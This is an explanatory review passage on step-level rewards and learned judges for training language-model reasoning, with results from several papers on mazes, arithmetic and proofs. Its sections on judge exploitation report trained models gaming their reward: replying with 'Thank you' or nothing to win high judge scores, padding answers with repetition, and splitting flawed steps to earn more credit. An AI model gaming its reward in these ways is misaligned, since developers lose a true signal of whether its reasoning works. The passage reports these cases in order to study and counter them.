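### Labels from people and from continuations

Training a judge requires examples of right and wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites both for the finding that judges trained on step labels are more reliable than judges trained on final results alone. But human labels are expensive, and annotators often disagree. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, mention a later project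 that discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because of such disagreement.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs no annotators. It labels each step by the success rate of continuations from just after it, the same kind of estimate that VinePPO uses:

label = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

Developers can use this fraction directly or round it to "right" or "wrong".

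Suppose a model working on the pens problem has written the false step "3 × 4 = 14" and then finishes the solution eight times. Five continuations correct the multiplication and reach the right answer, 10. One subtracts wrongly and gets 10 by luck, and the other two answer 12. Six of the eight are right, so the step's label is 0.75, and with a cut-off of one half the false step counts as right. Hard problems can produce the opposite error. If a true step in a competition problem leads to the right answer in only one continuation out of eight, its label is 0.125 and it counts as wrong. The method is also slow, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations.

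### Step rewards that come from the answer

Some newer methods do without a judge and describe their step rewards as verifiable, although the only thing they verify is the final answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, cut each trace into segments at points where the model was unsure what to write next. They then measured how much each segment changed the probability that the model gave to the known right answer:

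progress = P(right answer) after the segment − P(right answer) before it

They added 1.2 times this number to the usual GRPO advantage. Suppose that in trace B from the pens problem (3 × 4 = 14, 14 − 2 = 10), the model gives the answer 10 a probability of 0.5 before it writes anything, 0.2 after the first line and 0.95 after the second. Answer-only reward gave both lines an advantage of 0.5. The added term lowers the first line's advantage to 0.14 and raises the second's to 1.4. Both equations are false, but the second earns a lot of credit because it contains the right answer.

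GRPO-VPS seems to help models find answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model trained with it averaged 43.6% accuracy on four mathematics tests, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO, though most of that gain came from one test. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 52.3%, compared with 51.2%. Traces were also 11% to 14% shorter.

Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, used continuations instead. They cut traces at words such as "however" and "wait" and, like VinePPO, rewarded each step by how much it changed the model's success rate. Their aim was to shorten traces, and rewarding usefulness makes sense for that because a correct step can be unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1 flagged steps that contributed nothing in 312 of one small model's responses to 500 problems. Training with the step reward made traces much shorter with little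 or no loss of accuracy.

### How a model exploits a judge

Learned judges test the step itself, though imperfectly. They first proved useful for choosing among finished solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on Lightman's human labels and had it choose from 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH. The chosen solutions were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

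Training is a harder test of the judge, because the model keeps changing its output in whatever way raises the score. If the judge overrates some kind of text, the model will eventually learn to produce it. Cheng and colleagues argue that the usual way of assigning credit, which *DeepSeekMath* uses, makes this worse. It credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of those scores instead and gives no credit to steps after the weakest one.

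The following scores are invented but resemble a case in the paper. A trace opens with three sentences of planning, which the judge scores highly, and two mistakes follow.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit by sum | Credit by weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| False equation | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
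| Another false equation | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the opening more likely and the attempted solution less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. It can also raise its total score by adding more planning. Scoring by the weakest step removes that incentive because extra sentences can't raise the minimum.

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed step scores, it collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 its average on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the weakest-step rule, training was stable for more than 200 updates. At around update 270, however, the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had started replying with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge processes text from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings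 high scores even though no solution followed.

Cheng and colleagues call this kind of exploitation inevitable when the judge is the only source of reward. To counter it, they supplied the right answers to a tenth of the 8,000 training problems and rewarded the model for matching them. The table gives the average over the five tests for the best version saved during each run, so the results for the judge alone don't include the collapse.

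| Model | Before training | Answers only | Judge only | Judge, with answers to 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The paper gives an average of 49.3 for the judge alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the judge's five scores average 48.3. The combination beat answer-only reward on all three models, even though the answer-only runs had every answer. The largest gain, 5 points, is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from a single competition test.

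Even with some answers checked, doubling the weight of the judge's scores led the model to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. The judge didn't penalise the repetition. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which had no examples of it.

Judges may also reward correct answers rather than valid reasoning. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to mathematics and coding problems and had people rate the reasoning separately from the answer. Scores from two existing judges tracked the correctness of the answer much more closely than the validity of the reasoning. Lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions, and good reasoning with a slip at the end scored almost as badly as a complete failure. The researchers suggest that judges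 get this bias from training data sorted by final answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since one of the two judges was trained on human step labels.

### Rejecting lucky guesses

If a judge favours right answers anyway, one option is to check the answer by other means and have the judge look only for flaws in the derivation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, tested this with a strict reward:

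reward = 1 if the answer is right and the judge finds the derivation sound, otherwise 0

This gives one verdict per solution rather than a reward for each step, but the verdict depends on the steps. In the paper's example, a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and still gets the right answer, 4π. Experts annotated a sample of responses to university-level science and engineering questions and found that 17% had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

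The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. In the control runs, the same judge checked only the answer. Checking the derivation as well raised the average score over seven tests from 37.12% to 41.70% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.15% to 47.07% for the 14-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the smaller model's score rose from 21.0% to 29.6%. The larger model improved on six tests but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, and the paper doesn't explain why.

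This is some of the best evidence that judged reasoning can improve answers, because the judge, data and algorithm were the same in both conditions. It also shows how much the results depend on the judge. The researchers repeated the training with smaller models as the judge, and measured how often each judge spotted lucky guesses in a set of difficult cases.

| Judge and what it checks | Lucky guesses caught | 8B model after training | 14B model after training |
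|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, answer only | – | 35.04 | 39.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answer only | – | 37.12 | 43.15 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer and derivation | 22% | 34.40 | 42.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and derivation | 29% | 37.16 | 42.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, answer and derivation | 37% | 41.26 | 44.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answer and derivation | 46% | 41.70 | 47.07 |

With the two weakest judges, checking derivations was no better than having GPT-OSS-120B check answers alone. Even the best judge caught fewer than half of the lucky guesses, although this probably understates its usual performance, since the researchers had selected cases on which its verdicts varied between attempts. A judge can evidently help without being very accurate, and it may be enough to reject the more obvious lucky guesses.

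The gains may not come entirely from sounder reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B is much stronger than the models it judged, so its verdicts also transfer some of its knowledge of mathematics and science. The paper measures only final answers, so it is unclear how much the derivations improved.

### Penalising only what follows the first error

Rewarding only the final answer also wastes information in wrong solutions. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through.

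They therefore used a judge only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Every token in a correct solution gets a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. They computed advantages by averaging these values within each response and then subtracting the group's mean of those averages.

For the four pens traces, assume the judge is accurate and both lines of each trace are equally long. A and B have right answers, so they average 1. C, which reads 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 9, has one good line and averages 0.25. D starts with an error and averages 0. The group's average is 0.5625. C's true first line therefore gets an advantage of about −0.06, compared with −0.5 under answer-only reward, and its false second line gets −0.56. For stronger models, the researchers also raise negative advantages on good openings to zero, so C's first line would get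 an advantage of zero.

B still gets full credit for its two false equations, because the judge is never applied to solutions with right answers. *PRIME* does the reverse, using its judge to withhold reward from lucky guesses and giving nothing for good steps in failed attempts. The two methods could be combined.

The method beat answer-only GRPO on average over eight tests, mostly of competition mathematics:

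| Model | Answer-only reward | Judge's average score added | First-error method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The middle column shows an earlier approach, which mixes the judge's average score for a solution into its reward. All three models did worse with this approach than with answer-only reward, so whether a judge helps can depend on how developers use it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge's exact scores are hard to interpret, but that it can learn to locate the first error fairly reliably.

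They also tried to show that the good openings are valuable. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each opening got 32 continuations, so a problem could get about a thousand extra attempts. With that many attempts, the model might have solved some of these problems from scratch.

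The model learned to exploit even this limited use of a judge. It had to number its steps, and it split a large flawed step into many small ones so that more of the text came before the first error. The researchers largely stopped this by giving no reward for the text just before the error, over a span as long as the question.

### Judges trained with formal tools

Formal tools can supply accurate labels for training a judge, even though they can't check prose directly. Kamoi and colleagues had two language models write formal solutions to logic puzzles and formal proofs that the answers to word problems were right. They checked the logic steps with the solver Z3 and the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle. For each logic step, Z3 looks for a way to make the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion all true. If none exists, the step is valid. This process labeled 40,000 steps,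 of which half were wrong, without human annotators or repeated continuations.

The researchers then trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on these labels and tested them on ordinary prose. One test used mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first error. The score is the percent chance that a judge rates a correct step above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 50. Training on formal steps raised the score from 67.4 to 77.3 for a judge based on Llama 3.1 and from 75.9 to 85.8 for one based on Qwen2.5.

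The benefit was smaller when the judges chose the best of seven solutions. Either judge raised accuracy on mathematics by less than two points. On three kinds of task unlike the training data, such as keeping track of shuffled objects, the Llama judge raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.0%, but the Qwen judge raised it only from 69.7% to 70.7%.

Formal labels can also make a judge too strict. In one solution, the Llama judge gave only 0.68 to a step that harmlessly rounded 5.444 to 5.44, because of the rounding. Kamoi and colleagues didn't use their judges as a reward, so it is unknown whether a model in training could exploit them as easily as other judges.

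### DeepSeek's change of course

DeepSeek used a learned judge to reward individual reasoning steps in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) but abandoned the idea while developing DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or determine whether it is correct. Using a model as the judge also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained exploits the reward, and developers have to keep retraining the judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a related problem with a helpfulness judge, where training for higher scores could make the model worse at complex reasoning.

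The later experiments support much of this. Liu's model exploited the definition of a step, and Cheng's exploited the judge. But rewarding only answers doesn't help with proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to learned judges for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of defining steps by judging whole proofs. Its judge lists the faults in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

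Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the judge learned to match their scores. But the judge could give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults in it, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the checking model, and the judge's scores remained as accurate as before.

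The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Leaving out the format requirement, its reward is

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own report

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's score for its own proof and the judge's score. A model that writes a worthless proof and gives it full marks receives a reward of 0. If it instead reports the faults accurately and gives the proof 0, it receives 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate report receives 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix the faults before finishing.

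As the proofs improve, the judge has to learn to find subtler errors. Shao and colleagues ran the judge many times on each new proof, used the checking model to confirm any faults it reported, and trained the judge further on the results. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. DeepSeek's earlier objection still applies, since the judge needs retraining, but most of that work is now automatic.

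The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The results required a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable model without the judge, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed. They also didn't test whether judging each step would work better than judging the whole proof.

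## Mazes and synthetic arithmetic: invalid traces that still help

A proof can't be right if its steps are wrong. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to write logical proofs in ordinary language. The models first learned to imitate records of A* search, a classic method for finding shortest routes, and were then trained with rewards based on the same algorithm. On one test, a 3-billion-parameter model went from getting almost no proofs correct to getting as many as 93.5% correct.

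Most questions have an answer separate from the trace, so a trace might help a model find the answer even if its steps are false. Several experiments suggest this happens, and they are the strongest evidence against assuming that reasoning is useful because its steps are true.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30×30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of an A* search through it, and a route from start to goal.

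A* keeps an "open list" of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds up the moves taken to reach it and an estimate of the moves remaining, which is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. It closes the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it closes the goal. Suppose the search reaches cell (2, 3) in four moves and the goal is at (5, 5). The goal is three columns and two rows away, so the estimate is 5 and the total is 9. The trace records this as "create 2 3 c4 c5".

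A program can check such a trace by replaying it. It rejects the trace if the search enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the model's answer.

For comparison, the researchers shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct route but came with the record of a search through another maze. They trained one set of models on mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and another on mazes with randomly placed walls. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model gave a working route.

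| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

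Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. But they did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better, including on cave-like "drunkard's walk" mazes that neither had seen. When the researchers retrained the random-wall models from different starting values, the models trained on swapped traces again did better on all five maze types.

It isn't clear why the swapped traces help. They may teach the model general facts about grids, or the extra tokens may give it more computation before it answers. Testing meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't try it. Part of the advantage over correct traces may also be that a model can finish more easily when it doesn't have to keep track of a real search. About a third of the traces from the models trained on correct searches contained malformed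 text, compared with 4% to 10% from the models trained on swapped ones. Some traces ran to the 32,000-token limit without giving a route.

Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones before a right answer, especially when the search was long. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 88% of right answers came with a valid trace when searches were as long as those in training, compared with 52% on the longest searches.

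Valmeekam and colleagues then applied GRPO with a reward that depended only on the route. The results below are for new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

| Training mazes and traces | Routes that worked, before → after | Valid traces among those, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
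| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Accuracy rose every time, but validity barely changed in one correct-trace model and fell sharply in the other. In the third row, the share of all mazes with both a working route and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so the extra successes came with invalid traces.

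The pattern was different when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English:

| Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

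Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze, by 23 points on depth-first mazes. Swapped traces were no better than no traces on four of the five. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones because training on swapped traces still greatly improved the model. But most of that improvement came from training on the routes. They also warn that Qwen may already have been trained on maze problems. Even so, the most surprising earlier finding, that irrelevant traces work as well as correct ones, did not hold for the larger model.

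### Word problems with known dependencies

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap on iGSM, the computer-generated word problems introduced in the first section. One of their problems, reworded, gives these facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
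- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. iGSM keeps numbers small by replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16 instead of 39.

| Step | Quantity | Depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilea per manatee | Nothing | 18 |
| 2 | Manatees per marsh | Step 1 | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| 3 | Glands per manatee | Step 2 | 21 |
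| 4 | Organs per manatee | Steps 1 and 3 | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| 5 | Organs per marsh | Steps 2 and 4 | 21 × 16 = 14 |

The third column contains the problem's *dependency graph*, which records the quantities needed to calculate each of the others. The walruses don't appear because the answer doesn't depend on them. The facts don't include a way to calculate the last two quantities, so the model has to infer it from how the categories fit together.

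The checker described in the first section compares each step's inputs with this graph, and also tests the trace's definitions, arithmetic and final quantity. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic test. Adding manatees instead of glands to ilea in step 4 would be a subtler mistake. There are 21 manatees and 21 glands, so the total would still be right, but the trace would fail because it counted animals as organs.

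The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations (this example has five). The earlier figure, that 31.6% of right answers had invalid traces, comes from problems with 23 operations. The share was only 0.5% at 15 operations and 7.5% at 20.

### How invalid traces reached right answers

The breakdown of errors suggests that the model often reached the right answer through a flawed trace, rather than without using its trace. At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. Nearly half of these traces broke the rules of notation, such as by using an undefined symbol. Another 377 used the wrong quantity in a step, but this was usually harmless. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity still led to the right value, as in the manatee example, and in 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Both coincidences are more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic because its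 numbers are small and zeros are frequent.

Trace validity was also closely linked to correct answers, even on the hardest problems, which had 23 operations. By the counts in the paper, the model answered 94% of these problems correctly when its trace was valid and 32% when it wasn't. Always answering zero would score about 15%. The link doesn't prove that valid steps caused correct answers, since easier problems may produce both.

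Puduppully and colleagues also caution against treating a trace with no unnecessary steps as evidence that the model worked out the steps in advance. Their model almost never calculated quantities it didn't need, but every training question asked about the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked about an earlier one instead, the model more often calculated quantities it didn't need, and nearly all of these were steps toward the answer to the original question.

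### Scrambled and swapped traces

The researchers damaged the training traces either by swapping them between unrelated problems or by shuffling the words and symbols in only the first sentences of each trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
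| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Light scrambling did not reduce accuracy, although the model learned to write the scrambled part too and never produced a valid trace. Its small lead at 23 operations means little, since two models trained on correct traces differed by 10 points there. Heavier scrambling reduced accuracy, but the model still did far better than one without traces, getting 75% right at 15 operations compared with 25%.

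This shows that a trace can help despite failing the checker, but truth may still matter, because most of a lightly scrambled trace is still a correct calculation. The scrambling also affects the easiest part first, since a trace has to begin with a quantity that doesn't depend on any other. The scrambled words still include the names and values from those steps, which the model may be able to use. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the related argument that the tokens in a trace carry a computation from one step to the next, and that this role need not match their meaning as English text.

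Swapped traces were less useful than in the maze experiment. Even on familiar problems, they produced slightly lower accuracy than no traces. The average of 82% looks high because short problems make up most of the test. The model solved almost every problem with up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten. Beyond 15 operations, its accuracy was about the same as always answering zero, while models trained on correct traces reached 58% to 83%.

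Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes and word problems differ in how many sequential steps they require. An unfamiliar type of maze has a new layout but the same grid, whereas a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of calculations. A long chain requires the model to write down intermediate results, as discussed earlier for answer-only reward, and a trace about another problem doesn't contain them. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only on a model trained with correct traces, so it is unknown whether swapped traces would also fail on harder mazes.

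Correct traces can also differ in how well they prepare a model for harder problems. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, even unneeded ones, it did worse on problems with 15 operations (86.5%) but better on those with 23 (68.7%). A second run gave similar results. This is possibly because these traces are longer, so the model had already practised writing traces as long as the hardest problems require.

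### Rationales that end in the wrong answer

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested flawed rationales on ordinary pre-trained models. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B solve problems many times and sorted its rationales by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models to imitate only the rationales with right answers, only those with wrong answers, or solutions written by people. They tested the models on school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), short programming tasks (MBPP) and Countdown, in which a model must reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers.

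| Model | Test | Human-written | Synthetic, wrong answers | Synthetic, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

The models learned more from rationales with wrong answers than from correct human solutions. The reported accuracies are the best reached during each training run, so they are all somewhat inflated. The human-written baseline is also weak. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B already got 17% right without training when its prompt included four worked examples.

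Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Gemma-2-2B initially predicted the human solutions less accurately, with a loss of 0.86 compared with 0.57 for the synthetic rationales with right answers. When the larger Gemma model paraphrased the human solutions without changing the reasoning, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter version's from 30% to 37%.

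The second explanation is that a rationale with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. The researchers read ten of Gemma's rationales with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed rationales is for a problem in which a student has to choose four courses, including English and at least one in mathematics. It counts some combinations twice but still arrives at the correct total of nine, much as trace B did in the pens problem.

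To test how much false reasoning a model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B for thoroughly flawed rationales, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with rationales that had reached right answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed rationales to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. Before this training, the model had scored 12% without examples in its prompt. Both kinds of rationale came from the same model and were about equally easy to predict, so the decline is good evidence that content matters when style is roughly constant. The Countdown results also suggest that content matters, since right answers were more than twice as useful as wrong ones.

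### Imitation is not step reward

Most of these experiments change the text that a model imitates. They challenge the idea that synthetic rationales fail because they contain false steps, but they don't test what happens when a model writes its own steps and is rewarded for true ones. The maze experiment used reinforcement learning, but its reward didn't depend on the trace. Both the maze and iGSM studies had a checker that could have supplied step rewards, but neither used it for that purpose.

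Reinforcement learning can also reduce the effect of errors in the imitated text. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted six kinds of error into GSM8K solutions, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 361 versions of the data and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. After imitation, accuracy was 43.6% with clean data and averaged 13.8% when every example contained an error. Some of this drop must come from wrong final answers, which two thirds of the corrupted versions contained. After GRPO with correct answers, accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst version finished less than two percentage points behind the clean one.

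GRPO without any imitation reached only 35.0%, so the model needed some examples, but they did not have to be correct. In one run, Misra and colleagues trained it on eight short examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO it reached 69.3%, higher than with thousands of correct solutions. They conclude that imitation teaches the form of a trace and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. The result for any particular set of examples may partly reflect chance, since eight examples of correct addition led to only 60.9%. But the broader result is based on hundreds of runs, and it weakens the case for checking rationales carefully if answer-based training will follow. On the algorithmic puzzles in Yu and colleagues' study, by contrast, imitating more good traces improved the results of later reinforcement learning. GSM8K solutions follow a simple format, which a model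 may be able to learn from fewer examples.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, found a possible use for false steps. They trained Qwen3-4B to continue from solutions that opened with a deliberate mistake, rewarding only correct final answers. On test problems that also began with a mistake, the model got 24 out of 100 right, compared with 19 after ordinary GRPO, but with so few problems the difference could easily be chance. Both versions scored 41 on normal problems.

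### Traces for readers

Even if valid steps don't make a model more accurate, people who rely on its traces may still want them to be true. This was also the main argument for correcting the functional-group claims in chemistry. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, studied both accuracy and readability. (Kambhampati also worked on the maze and iGSM studies, so the three are not fully independent.)

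They trained models to answer questions about short passages. In one example, the passage mostly lists a man's past jobs, and the question asks where he worked while he was also employed at a certain university. A correct trace contains a statement that the question concerns something happening *during* another period, then a quotation of the line about his museum job. An incorrect trace contains the wrong kind of relation and a quotation about the wrong job, but is still followed by the right answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers after training on each kind of trace.

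| Model | Test | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

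Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including the one with the largest model. But in five of the seven, training without traces worked better than training with correct ones. These models could often pick out an answer directly from the passage, so the experiment is weak evidence about problems that require written steps.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw only one kind: long traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations of them, or the short correct traces from the first experiment. People rated the correct traces 4.86 and the R1 traces 3.31 for how well they helped them understand the model's conclusion. People also found the R1 traces much more mentally demanding. Yet training on R1 traces produced the most accurate model in most cases, and training on the short correct traces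 produced the least accurate.

The researchers conclude that developers should separate the traces they use for training from the explanations they show to users. But the ratings don't show that people prefer correct traces to incorrect ones. The correct traces were also much shorter and followed a fixed pattern, and nobody rated the incorrect ones. Readers might not notice the difference, because an iGSM trace that uses the wrong quantity can look faultless unless they compare each step with the original problem.

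## Does checking the steps improve transfer?

A model trained with step rewards did better on unfamiliar charts than one that had imitated synthetic rationales. This may be because the rewards favoured true steps, but switching from imitation to verified step rewards also changes at least four other things, any of which could affect how a model handles new tasks.

### What changes besides the truth of the steps

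One difference from imitation is that the model learns from its own text. A model trained by imitation practises continuing somebody else's rationale, but at test time it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Chandra and colleagues' results also suggest that models learn more easily from text similar to what they already write.

Reinforcement learning also trains on failed attempts. GRPO lowers the probability of traces with below-average reward, such as trace D in the pens problem (3 × 4 = 14, 14 − 2 = 12). Imitation makes a mistake less likely only by making other text more likely.

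The methods also differ in how much feedback they give per trace. Imitation gives a target for every token, answer-only reward gives one number for the whole trace, and step rewards fall in between. Step scores can also distinguish traces that have the same answer reward, which can help even if the scores measure something other than whether the steps are true.

The methods also use different amounts of computation. If a model samples eight 500-token traces for each question, it generates 4,000 tokens and then trains on them. A model that imitates one 500-token rationale trains on only those 500 tokens.

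Comparing step rewards with answer-only reward removes most of these differences, because both models write their own traces and learn from failures. But step rewards still give more feedback on each trace, so this comparison can't show that the truth of the steps is what matters.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Program execution would be a good setting for a cleaner test, because the same record can supply true rationales and check a model's own steps. Researchers would train copies of one model on one set of problems in six ways:

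| Arm | Training | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked rationales | Imitate a larger model's rationales that reach the right answer | Starting point for comparison |
| Checked rationales | Imitate rationales for the same questions in which every step is true | Truth, against unchecked rationales |
| Own successes | Imitate the model's own traces that reach the right answer | Authorship, against unchecked rationales |
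| Answer-only reward | Reward right answers | Learning from failures, against own successes |
| Usefulness reward | Also score each step by how much it raises the model's success rate | Dense feedback, against answer-only reward |
| Verified step reward | Score each step against the execution record instead | Truth, against usefulness reward |

Discarding flawed rationales would leave an easier set of questions, so the researchers would have to replace those rationales. The model would also have to keep generating new successful rationales as it improved, as in *STaR*, or it would be imitating an outdated version of itself.

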